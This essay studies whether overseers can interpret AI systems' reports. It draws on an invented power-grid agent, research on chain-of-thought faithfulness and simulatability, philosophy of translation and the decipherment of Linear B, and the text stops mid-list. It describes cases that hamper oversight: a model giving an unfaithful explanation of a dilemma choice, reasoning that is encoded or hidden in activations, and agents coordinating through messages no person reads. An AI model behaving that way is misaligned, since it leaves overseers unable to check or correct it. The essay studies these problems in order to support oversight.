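# Whether overseers can interpret an AI system's reports given differences in speed, context and sensory channels

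## What it takes to understand an AI system's report

An AI system's report is anything the system produces that a person reads to learn what the system did, found or represents internally. An overseer is a person or body responsible for checking what the system does, and relies heavily on these reports. Even when a report is honest, accurate and written in familiar words, an overseer may fail to understand it because the system writes faster than people read, draws on more text than anyone can hold in mind, or takes in signals that no human sense registers.

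### From tokens to a report

Most such reports come from language models, which are a kind of neural network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network reproduces patterns in a very large body of examples. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network works, so overseers can't look them up when an output is puzzling.

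A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English, though the ratio differs in other languages. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer turns these lists into new ones. Anthropic's research announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, which is also hard to decode. Interpretability is the study of what activations represent and how they produce behaviour, and some of its newer tools turn activations into sentences. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-word report takes about 400 runs.

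A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to a working memory, separate from the far larger body of text used in training. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so a bigger window is not automatically better. Because the window holds the instructions, any documents supplied, the results of earlier steps and the response so far, a short report may depend on a long text that appears nowhere in it.

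Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A system with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. Just before the end, it wrote that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit well, gave an obscure reason, and then chose the coffee bean, which was correct. A reader can see which candidates came up, but not quite why the system chose the right one. Readers often see even less, because a model's output can include reasoning tokens that do not appear in the answer, as OpenAI notes. Some experimental designs carry reasoning from step to step in activations without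 writing it as text, which researchers call latent reasoning.

An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools. Some of the tokens it writes are commands, such as a database query or an instruction to a machine. Software executes them and adds the results to the context window, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. The software can also keep a log of each command and result. An ordinary program writes this log, so it is a different kind of evidence from the model's own account of events.

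### One line from a power grid

In an invented case, an agent monitors a regional power grid overnight and has permission to shift load between lines. In the morning, the shift engineer finds one line from the agent: "03:12. Type-6 ripple at Ashby again. Handled as agreed with the dispatch agent. No further action." She could ask for several other reports on what happened.

| Kind of report | In the grid case |
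|---|---|
| Answer | The line itself |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning that the agent wrote before it shifted load at 03:12 |
| Action log | A timed record of every sensor query and switching command |
| Message to another agent | The exchange at midnight with the system that schedules power stations |
| Self-description | The agent's reply when the engineer asks why it acted, or how sure it was |

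She is one of several overseers. She reads about switching commands after the agent has issued them. If the operator had required her approval before each one, she would have been what Bengio and colleagues call a human in the loop. The operator's managers decided to install the agent and must decide whether to keep it. The developer collects evidence about how its model behaves in use, an independent auditor may check whether the arrangement complies with a standard, and a regulator may want an explanation if the power fails. These people need different things from the same line, and they have very different amounts of time and background knowledge for interpreting it.

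### Intelligible and faithful

A report is intelligible if a reader can understand it well enough to predict or check something. It is faithful if it matches the process or state it describes. For written reasoning, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between how information flows through a model's internal states and how the visible text gradually expresses it. Unlike intelligibility, that relation doesn't depend on who is reading.

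Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe a report that anyone can understand but that is unfaithful. They gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model drove on, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved, again killing the men, so the principle it had stated did not determine its choice.

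Conversely, a chain of thought can be faithful but hard to read. If one that matches the model's computation is rewritten in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols, it remains as faithful as before, but hardly anyone can read it unaided. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They score a chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the person who asked the question can follow it) and separately from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A chain in a language other than the user's scores 0 for legibility, but can still score 4 for coverage if an expert who translates it finds every necessary step. Coverage doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the text can contain all the reasoning needed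 for an answer that the model reached another way. Emmons and colleagues used coverage instead because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly.

A reader can also understand a sentence in a model's reasoning without knowing whether it affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two steps in one model's solution to a geometry problem. In both, the model wrote that it might have made an error and proposed to check. To measure each step's effect, the researchers restarted the model many times from the text just before and just after it, and counted how often the model reached its original answer. The first step made no difference. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point, raised the proportion from about 52% to about 94%. The researchers then asked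 other language models to pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone. Capable models did better than a crude baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematical problems, so the gap may be a different size for a large agent on a power grid. An engineer who read the whole chain of thought behind the 03:12 decision could still understand every sentence but be unable to tell from the wording which ones led the agent to move the load.

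Intelligibility and faithfulness tend to go together in some conditions. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by an average of 1.5 points, while training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1. The differences are small, and an AI grader assigned the scores. The two also don't have to go together. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still gave accurate answers.

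### Prediction as a test of understanding

Feeling that one has understood a report is poor evidence of having understood it. *State over Tokens* warns that text that seems rational can raise a reader's trust without justifying it. A better sign is what the reader can do afterwards, such as whether the engineer can predict what the agent will do if the ripple returns at three in the afternoon, when the lines carry more load. Another is whether she can check one of the agent's claims against something it did not write, such as the meter at Ashby.

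Researchers call the predictive version of this test simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with formalising it as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. Mayne and colleagues ran it on 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answered a question, for example whether a patient described in a few lines had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer and had to guess how the first would answer a similar question about a patient who differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

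gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 points of error, a gain of one third. Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction, with gains between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. However, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess.

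That is decent evidence that self-descriptions are informative, at least about yes-or-no judgements on tidy descriptions, but the evidence is weaker in messier conditions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test on explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Across five predictors, explanations from two models did not improve predictions. After those models were trained further, their explanations helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The engineer's question about the ripple looks more like this second setting than the first.

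Mayne and colleagues present the test as a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can score zero either because it is false or because the predictor could not make sense of it. Where all five predictors went wrong together, the wording was probably clear and the content at fault. In other cases, the test makes it hard to separate the two failures. The predictors were AI models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such readers can bypass the explanation and predict by other means. They might also understand an encoding that a person could not. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave the task to human users as well as AI judges, which comes closer to the overseer's position. However, studies with people are slow and difficult to scale, so AI readers supply much of the evidence.

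Prediction is the most testable part of understanding, but it may not be all of it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone who approves an AI system should be able to trace why the conclusion of its safety case follows, explain the case in their own words, predict how it would fare if conditions changed, challenge it, and say how it would have to be revised. Decision makers may rely on someone else's understanding of part of the case if they do so explicitly and state their grounds. They should also keep a register of what they do not understand, noting whether the decision depends on each entry. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have not yet tested these proposals on actual decision makers. The register is still a useful idea for reading an AI system's reports, because it ties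 the amount of understanding required to the decision at hand.

### Four ways to miss the meaning

Suppose the engineer reads the line about Ashby and cannot use it to predict or check anything. One way to find out why is to ask what else she would need to do so.

An overseer might fail to understand an AI system's report because she lacks the time to read it. Suppose the system's reasoning and logs from one night run to four million tokens, about three million words, and she has half an hour before the next shift. Even if every word is plain English, she can't read them all. More readers, a good summary or a slower agent would help.

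The words "as agreed" are ordinary, but an overseer who hasn't seen the two agents' midnight exchange can't know what they agreed, however much time she has. They may have agreed that a ripple below a certain size calls for moving load west and letting the crew sleep. Showing her the exchange would solve the problem, which is easy if somebody kept it and knows that it is the relevant one.

Even with the whole record, she might still have no access to the event itself. The agent detected the ripple from tiny shifts in voltage timing across four hundred sensors, which no person can see or hear. Engineers have long built instruments to measure things people can't perceive, and a plot of the signal might be enough. But the plot might also obscure the pattern across sensors that the agent responded to.

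The agent may have sorted disturbances into types that proved useful for predicting faults, and "type-6" may cut across every category that engineers use. In that case, she can see a wavy line on the plot but cannot tell why it belongs with last Tuesday's and not with Monday's. She needs to learn the concept, from a short definition if one exists, or otherwise from many examples with someone or something to correct her guesses.

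These shortages can occur together, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a summary that saves time may drop the sentence that explained what "as agreed" meant. Not every overseer needs all four fixed. A repair crew can find out whether the Ashby line is safe to touch by testing it, without knowing what "type-6" means. But a manager deciding whether to let the agent run unattended for another year needs to know whether a type-6 ripple is the kind that leads to a blackout.

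## Philosophical arguments that some signs could not be understood

The engineer on the power grid may lack time, context, a sense or a concept, but each of these could in principle be supplied. Philosophers and novelists have imagined a harder case, in which a reader who has the whole text, unlimited time and a speaker who hides nothing still can't understand. If such cases exist, some reports might stay unreadable whatever tools an overseer had. The best-known arguments concern animals, aliens and foreign languages, and most of them support a narrower conclusion than the people who quote them suppose.

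### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Readers often explain the remark through his idea of a form of life, the shared activities in which words have their use. People learn the word "slab" by building things together and "pain" by comforting one another. A lion does none of this, so even if it spoke English, it could not mean what we mean. *If an alien could talk could we understand it* applies a version of this explanation to extraterrestrials and gives grounds for both optimism and pessimism about understanding them. Maden (2026), in *Wittgenstein*, suggests that we might never understand the messages of alien intelligences if they live and perceive differently enough from us.

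Wittgenstein mentions forms of life three pages after his remark about the lion, not alongside it, and writes that we have to accept them as given. He then imagines people who disagree about colours, one calling a flower red and another calling it blue, and asks what right we would have to treat their words as our colour words. He says there are differences of degree here. If so, two speakers can share a word more or less fully, depending on how far they agree in applying it.

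Just before his remark about the lion, Wittgenstein describes how someone can come to a country with entirely strange traditions, master its language, and still not understand its people. He says this is not because the visitor doesn't know what they are saying to themselves, and writes that "we cannot find our feet with them."

Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, uses this setting and Wittgenstein's manuscripts to test the rival readings. The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker took the remark to mean that lions live so differently from people that no noise they made could count as speech. Schroeder finds the point plausible but doubts that Wittgenstein would have made it this way, since nobody could convey that time travel is impossible by saying that a time traveller would never get as far back as the 18th century. Hanjo Glock, another Wittgenstein scholar, suggested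 that lions might have a language of complex growls and roars that we could never learn. But Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand *him*, the lion, rather than "his language". He also held elsewhere in the book that we could not call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them.

Wittgenstein's manuscripts support a psychological reading of his remark about the lion. In an earlier version, he adds that the lion becomes an enigma to us through a certain kind of behaviour. In another, he continues that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we wouldn't necessarily understand him, because he gets angry when we see no reason for it and what excites us leaves him unmoved. Schroeder concludes that Wittgenstein lets the lion talk only so that nothing in its mind stays hidden. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride may kill all his predecessor's cubs,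 and this would seem just as strange to us if he told us he planned to do it. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, also contrasts the original context with the remark's "incredibly muddled reception". The textual case is strong, and on this reading we would find the lion alien even though we could easily translate what he said.

Schroeder distinguishes three things that people call understanding someone: being able to predict what he will do, seeing how his actions serve his aims, and being able to imagine doing the same oneself. It is possible to have the first without the other two. In a Monty Python sketch, a shop assistant puts a bag over his head whenever he hears the word "mattress". His colleagues know exactly when he will do it, but nobody can make sense of it. An overseer can usually do without the ability to imagine acting as the system does. She can't so easily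 do without knowing its reasons, even if her predictions have been good so far, because she may need them to predict what it will do in new cases. A customer who has learned only the rule about "mattress" has no idea what the assistant will do when he hears "pillow", but someone who knew why he did it might.

Wittgenstein makes a related remark that bears more directly on AI systems. He writes that even God could not have found out which person we were talking about by inspecting our minds. Schroeder illustrates the point with someone who proposes a game of chess to a listener who has come across several regional versions of the rules and wonders which one the speaker means. The speaker can say which version he meant if asked, but he did not run through the rules while he spoke, so nobody could have found the answer by looking into his mind at that moment. What he meant depends on his abilities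 and on the context of the remark. For the same reason, an engineer with a complete list of an agent's activations at 03:12 might still not be able to work out what "as agreed" meant. The argument may apply only in part to AI systems, since researchers can trace how earlier text affects a model's later states, and nobody can do this in comparable detail for a human speaker.

### The tick and the bat

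The biologist Jakob von Uexküll located the barrier in the senses. He used the word *umwelt* for the world as an organism senses it and acts in it. His best-known example, from *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is the female tick. She has no eyes and cannot hear, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig. There she waits for a mammal to pass, sometimes for a very long time. Uexküll reported that an institute in Rostock had kept unfed ticks alive for eighteen years. The smell of butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way through the hair to a bare patch and bores in. Of the mammal's many properties, only its smell, its warmth and the feel of its hair and skin affect what she does.

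*If a lion could talk*, a piece on translation between species, calls an animal's perceptual world, or umwelt, impenetrable and claims that we would have to step into it to truly translate the animal's language. It also quotes the science writer Stephen Budiansky, who replied to Wittgenstein that we probably could understand a talking lion, but "He just would not be a lion any more."

Uexküll's tick is weaker evidence for impenetrability than it first appears. He described the tick's world in a few paragraphs, and anyone who has read them can predict that the tick will drop onto a warm object that smells of butyric acid, whether or not the object is a mammal. He did not need to smell the acid as the tick does. His example does show that two creatures in the same place can respond to entirely different features of it, so an observer who attends only to what she notices will misread the other's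 behaviour.

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is about what Uexküll's description may still leave out. Bats navigate by emitting cries and detecting the echoes. Nagel assumes that they have experiences, which means that there is something it is like to be a bat. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic, but this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel concludes that there may be facts that no human language can express, and that we can have reason to believe in them without being able to state them. In the version of the essay in *Mortal Questions*, he admits that such facts are so peculiar that some people may doubt they are real.

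Nagel's claim is only about what experiences are like. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books put it, we could know all about the brain mechanisms of a bat's sonar and have no idea what the sonar experiences are like. Nagel also imagines a Martian scientist who cannot see. The Martian could understand a rainbow as a physical phenomenon, but never the human concept of one, which depends on how rainbows look to us. So even if Nagel is right, people could understand a bat's report that there is a moth two metres ahead, and check it with a tape measure. The line "Type-6 ripple at Ashby again" is the same kind of report. Nagel's argument would apply to an AI system's report only if the system had experiences and the report described what they were like.

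### Lem's scientists and Hölderlin's sign

In two novels, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined scientists who gather plenty of evidence but cannot interpret it. In *Solaris* (1961), an ocean that covers a whole planet seems to be intelligent and produces enormous, intricate structures. Researchers fill libraries with descriptions and classifications of these structures. The ocean also makes living copies of people from the researchers' memories, but nobody finds out why, or whether it is trying to communicate. In *His Master's Voice* (1968), a secret American project studies a repeating signal from space. The scientists use part of it as a recipe to make a strange substance, but they never establish what the signal means or whether they have used it for anything like its purpose.

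A novel can't prove that such a signal is possible, but the second story illustrates the difference between using a signal and fully understanding it. Lem's scientists can get a repeatable result from part of the signal without knowing what the rest means. An overseer might be in a similar position with a code that reliably precedes a certain switching command. She can use it as a warning without knowing what else it conveys.

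The German poet Friedrich Hölderlin wrote, in a draft of his hymn "Mnemosyne", that we are a sign, *deutungslos*, without interpretation. Martin Heidegger discussed the line in his lectures *What Is Called Thinking?* (1951–52). He argued that what most calls for thought withdraws from us, and that people are drawn after it and so point towards it. This makes them a sign, but one without an interpretation, because what it points to has withdrawn. A key or dictionary can help with a sign whose code is unknown, but not with one whose object is out of reach in this way. Heidegger's subject is the human condition, so the passage gives little guidance on whether a particular message is readable.

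### Davidson's reply

Davidson (1974), by contrast, argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that even the idea of a wholly unintelligible language makes no sense. He rejected the view that different peoples or periods might organise experience through entirely different systems of concepts, noting that its defenders keep describing the alien system in their own words. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", and then used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. The same point could be made about Uexküll, who described the tick's world in human language.

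Davidson ties concepts to language, so he holds that two groups have different conceptual schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other. He first considers total failure of translation, in which we could translate no significant range of the other group's sentences. Davidson thinks anything showing that an activity could not be translated would also show that it was not speech. He refuses to assume this, however, because doing so would simply make translatability part of the definition of a language.

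Davidson begins with the attitudes that speech involves. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intentionally represent himself as believing it. It seems unlikely that we could credit him with such fine-grained attitudes without translating his words. A chain of translators does not help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. We would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated *them* correctly.

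The defender of alien schemes therefore needs some mark of a language that doesn't rely on translation. Davidson finds two proposals in the literature and rejects both:

1. A language is whatever organises the world, or experience. But one can only organise things that are already distinct. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered by an instruction to organise the closet itself and not the things in it. A language that sorts familiar things, such as lost buttons and stubbed toes, must be very like our own.
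2. A language is whatever fits the world, or experience. But for a theory to fit all the possible evidence is simply for it to be true. An alien scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable".

The second proposal fails, Davidson argues, because we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. He relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to entail, for each of its sentences, a statement of the form

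*s* is true if and only if *p*

where *s* names the sentence and *p* is its translation into the language of the theory. For German, one such statement would be: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Take away the translation, and nothing remains to put on the right-hand side.

Partial failure of translation is a separate case, because the part we can translate might make the rest stand out. Davidson grants that local failures are intelligible. One language may have a simple word that another lacks, and we can see this because the two languages pick out the same objects. But he denies that we could always tell a difference in concepts from a difference in belief. If a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl", he may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use "yawl" for the boats that you call ketches. An interpreter has to work out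 what he means and what he believes together, and can only start by assuming that he is right about most things, a policy that Davidson calls charity. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

A case like the yawl could arise on the power grid. If the agent writes "type-6" about a ripple that looks to the engineer like a type-4, it may have made a mistake, or its types may differ from hers. The principle of charity favours the second explanation when the agent's other reports have proved accurate. This is a sensible way to learn what a term means, but it could also lead her to excuse real errors by reinterpreting them. In such a case, she can't judge separately whether she has understood the report and whether it is accurate.

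### Answers to Davidson

The most direct objection to Davidson's argument is that it concerns what we could recognise, and the world may contain more than that. Nagel makes this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he accuses Davidson of a form of idealism, the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. As Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot grasp some truths that other adults can. These people's inability to conceive of something plainly doesn't show that it doesn't exist. Similarly, beings might exist whose minds surpass ours by as much as ours surpass these people's, and they might grasp truths that we never could.

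Edward accepts that this is the natural view but doubts that it refutes Davidson, because Nagel never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. He compares Nagel's argument to a case against determinism that only explains why people find free will intuitive. In Edward's own example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board using only concepts the child has, such as a king and a move. The child can't follow, and further tests suggest that this child never will, except in simple positions. So a language can express a truth that some of its speakers cannot understand. Davidson could hold that any truth stated in another language can also be stated in ours, and still allow that superior beings know things we could never grasp.

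This clears Davidson of the charge of idealism, but it also makes his conclusion much less reassuring for an overseer. An AI system's report might be translated into English sentence by sentence and still leave every reader in the child's position. It also fits poorly with Davidson's account of how people arrive at translations. His interpreter matches a speaker's sentences with the conditions that, as far as she can tell, make them true. She cannot do this for a sentence whose translation she can't understand, so she would have to depend on a Saturnian to translate it, and judge the Saturnian by the parts of the work she could check.

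*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) challenges a different step in Davidson's argument. In its experiments, artificial agents with no prior language developed a signalling protocol because they needed one to succeed at a task. The paper claims that the protocol meets the criteria for what Wittgenstein called a language game, an activity in which words have rule-governed uses, because the agents used the signals regularly, in coordinated activity, and with public criteria of correctness. If so, an observer could have evidence that something is language-like from what the agents do with it, before translating any of the signals. Davidson could answer that regular signalling falls short of speech, which requires finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and that anyone who can say what the signals coordinate has already begun to translate. This is a reasonable defence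 of his thesis, but an overseer still has reason to worry about unread messages between agents, whether or not they count as a language, because they change what the agents do.

Davidson's argument helps overseers least with partial failures of understanding, since he never denied that they happen. An overseer could understand nineteen of a report's twenty sentences when the decision depends on the twentieth. But Davidson does give a reason to think that the nineteen help in locating the gap. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, describes the opposite predicament, which he remembers from school. A pupil who has understood nothing cannot answer when the teacher asks the question in the title, because he would need to have understood a little to say what he didn't understand.

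### Shared words without shared activities

Language models reverse the case of Wittgenstein's lion as most people imagine it. They were trained on enormous amounts of human writing and use our words fluently, but they have never comforted anyone in pain or carried a slab. Philosophers have drawn on Wittgenstein to ask whether such a system takes part in our language games or only produces text that makes it appear to.

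Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, answers that people and language models play a new sort of language game in which only the people are accountable. The receiver alone enforces standards of correctness, and an output counts as a reason or as evidence only if people treat it as one. When a colleague tells the engineer that no further action is necessary, he commits himself. She can challenge him, and he may lose her trust or his job if he was careless. On Fenoglio's account, the agent's "No further action" commits nobody until a person decides to rely on it. A more capable model would not change this, but misunderstanding it would have more serious consequences.

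One objection to this account is that experiments have found models with some limited and unreliable ability to report on their own internal states. Fenoglio replies that a reliable link between a state and a report is only a causal fact, whereas making a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. He acknowledges that no evidence about behaviour could establish that a system occupies such a position, which makes the thesis hard to test. He leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems that position. The thesis also settles less about intelligibility than it might seem to, because engineers can read a pressure gauge even though it makes no commitments.

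Wittgenstein observed that when someone truthfully confesses what he was thinking, what counts is his truthfulness and what we can conclude from it, not whether the confession meets the criteria for a true description of a process. If Fenoglio is right, a model has no such standing as a truthful speaker, so overseers have to check whether its self-descriptions are faithful, meaning that they match the process they describe.

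Demichelis is pessimistic for a different reason. He discusses an image classifier that learned to label snowy scenes as wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, and so applied our word to something else. He compares the case to W. V. O. Quine's imagined linguist, who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or something else. Demichelis argues that people can't state the rules by which they apply words either, so we can get only partial interpretations of such a system, never a complete explanation. The classifier is much simpler than a current language model, however, and the example is more encouraging than he allows. The researchers who trained it had picked the photographs to produce this flaw, and their test subjects noticed the reliance on snow without a complete explanation, after seeing which parts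 of a picture had mattered to the answer.

The opposing view is that training on human text already supplies much of the common ground. In written language, people give orders, correct one another, complain about repairs and explain what they meant. A system that predicts such text well must have learned a great deal about how we use words, even if it never took part in those exchanges. Fenoglio grants that models capture regularities in human linguistic practice. *Language as Mathematical Structure* (2026) considers a related dispute between semantic field theory, which treats language as a mathematical structure, and the theory of language games. If much of meaning is structural, a learner could acquire that part from text alone.

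The evidence from prediction tests favours this view for ordinary subjects. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations helped others to predict the models' answers, which would be surprising if the words in those explanations only superficially resembled ours. Davidson's argument also supports the view, because he thinks agreement on a very large number of sentences makes interpretation possible. Fenoglio can accept all of this, since he is asking who is accountable for a sentence, while the opposing view concerns whether its words have a familiar use. The two sides disagree about what kind of correction can sustain a practice with right and wrong uses. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* treats the reward that agents receive for success at a task as enough. Fenoglio thinks only people who hold one another to account can sustain such a practice.

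Common ground from training text covers only the activities that people have written about. Nobody had written about type-6 ripples before the agent began to sort them, and no person took part in the exchange that "as agreed" refers to. These expressions have their use in an activity between machines, so the engineer is like Wittgenstein's traveller, who speaks a country's language but doesn't understand its people. Wittgenstein thought that some people could learn to judge whether another person's feelings were genuine, through long experience and an occasional tip from a better judge. The engineer might learn to read the agent in a similar way, if the developer keeps the same model in use for long enough.

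## How unknown languages are deciphered, and when they are not

The engineer who can't interpret "type-6" can still read the rest of the sentence. Field linguists and decipherers of ancient scripts have sometimes started without understanding a single word. Comparing their successes and failures suggests what a reader needs when there is no dictionary.

### Translating from scratch

W. V. O. Quine's "gavagai" case, from *Word and Object* (1960), is the most basic version of the problem, because the speaker's language is unrelated to any the translator knows. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator guesses that he means "Lo, a rabbit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains how she would test the guess. Once she has worked out which of his words mean yes and no, she points at things and asks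 "Gavagai?" He says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl. In time she can pair his sentence with hers, because the same stimulation that prompts him to agree to "Gavagai" prompts her to agree to "Lo, a rabbit".

This still doesn't settle whether the word refers to rabbits or to their parts. She could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then he would say yes even if gavagai referred to parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the fact is hard to discover.

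Quine thought a second argument was stronger. Two theories of the world can fit every possible observation and still differ about things nobody observes. A translator who has matched all the speaker's observation sentences could therefore attribute either theory to the speaker. Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the usual gap between theory and evidence, which leads nobody to deny that there are facts about trees. Quine replied that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about trees but still leaves the translation open. Other critics, including Hanjo Glock, object that the argument would apply to our own words too, so a speaker would not know whether she herself meant rabbits or rabbit parts.

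An overseer can leave this dispute unresolved. Quine's rival translations agree, by construction, on everything the speaker would say in any observable situation, so she would make the same predictions with either. She can, however, be misled simply because she has seen only some of those situations. If every type-6 ripple so far has been both slow and near a wind farm, the agent might be using the term for either feature, and the two guesses will lead to different predictions when a slow ripple appears away from a wind farm.

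In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson describes an interpreter who starts from the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he holds them true. She works out what they mean using the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. Coherence means assuming that the speaker's beliefs are broadly consistent with one another. Correspondence means assuming that he responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would in his place, and is usually right about them.

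Both philosophers therefore assume that the two parties have a lot in common. Quine's translator and her informant stand in front of the same rabbit, receive similar stimulation from it, and can say yes and no to each other. To choose between rival translations in practice, she also assumes that he believes in rabbits, as she does, rather than in time-slices of rabbits. Davidson also assumes that the two parties share a logic and many beliefs. Neither philosopher lets the translator bet that a newly encountered human language is related to one linguists already know, a shortcut that *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* mentions.

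Two speakers could also have little in common except a job. Analysis and Synthesis' *If an alien could talk* (2026) discusses Andy Weir's novel *Project Hail Mary*, in which a human astronaut and an alien who perceives by sound learn each other's languages. Charity would help little in general conversation, because their lives are too different for the human to guess what truths the alien might be expressing. But they are trying to save their home stars from the same microbe, and they first talk about physics, chemistry and airlocks. The human already knows many truths in these subjects and can look for them in what the alien says. The case is fictional, but the engineer and her agent are in a similar position, since both work to keep the same grid running.

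### How Linear B became readable

A decipherer cannot question a speaker of the language. Linear B is a script that palace scribes in Crete and mainland Greece used on clay tablets more than 3,000 years ago. Arthur Evans dug up thousands of inscriptions at Knossos from 1900 onwards, and for half a century nobody could read them. Chadwick (1970), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, compares the task with breaking a code but notes that a codebreaker ordinarily knows which language the message is in. With Linear B, both the script and the language were unknown.

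Scholars learned a lot about the script before they could pronounce any of it. It has just under 90 signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for one sign per word. It therefore had to be a syllabary, in which each sign represents a syllable such as *pa* or *ti*. Many tablets showed recognisable pictures of horses, pigs or chariots beside numerals, so they were lists. The word before the sum at the bottom of a list had to mean "total".

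Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, then looked for grammar. She showed that the word for "total" had one form for men and some animals and another for women and other animals, so the language marked gender. She also found sets of words that were identical except for their endings. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* uses the Italian word for "good", *buono* or *buona*, to explain why these sets mattered. A syllabary would write the two forms as *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. Their final signs differ but share a consonant, and a reader can infer this without knowing which consonant it is.

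Michael Ventris, an architect, extended the method. Palaima (2017) notes that Ventris gave Kober credit for the first systematic analysis, and implicitly for the grid that later became associated with him. In the grid, signs in the same row share a consonant and signs in the same column share a vowel. Ventris found evidence for the columns in gender endings. If the masculine words all end alike, as in the Latin *dominus* and *servus*, then their final signs probably share a vowel. Scribes' variant spellings helped too, because people tend to confuse signs that sound similar. By February 1952, the grid included these rows, with each sign represented by its modern number:

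| | Column I | Column II | Column V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row VII | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Row VIII | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Row IX | 73 | 15 | 80 |

The grid was still silent, but one correct sound would now reveal something about every other sign in the same row and column. Ventris made three guesses in June 1952:

1. Sign 08 was *a*, because it was very common at the start of words. A plain vowel is rare in the middle of words in a syllabary, since most vowels there follow a consonant and form part of its sign.
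2. Sign 06 was *na*, because it resembled the sign for *na* in a related script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. This made everything in row VIII begin with *n*.
3. The vowel in column I was *i*, partly because of another resemblance to the Cypriot script. Sign 30 therefore had to be *ni*.

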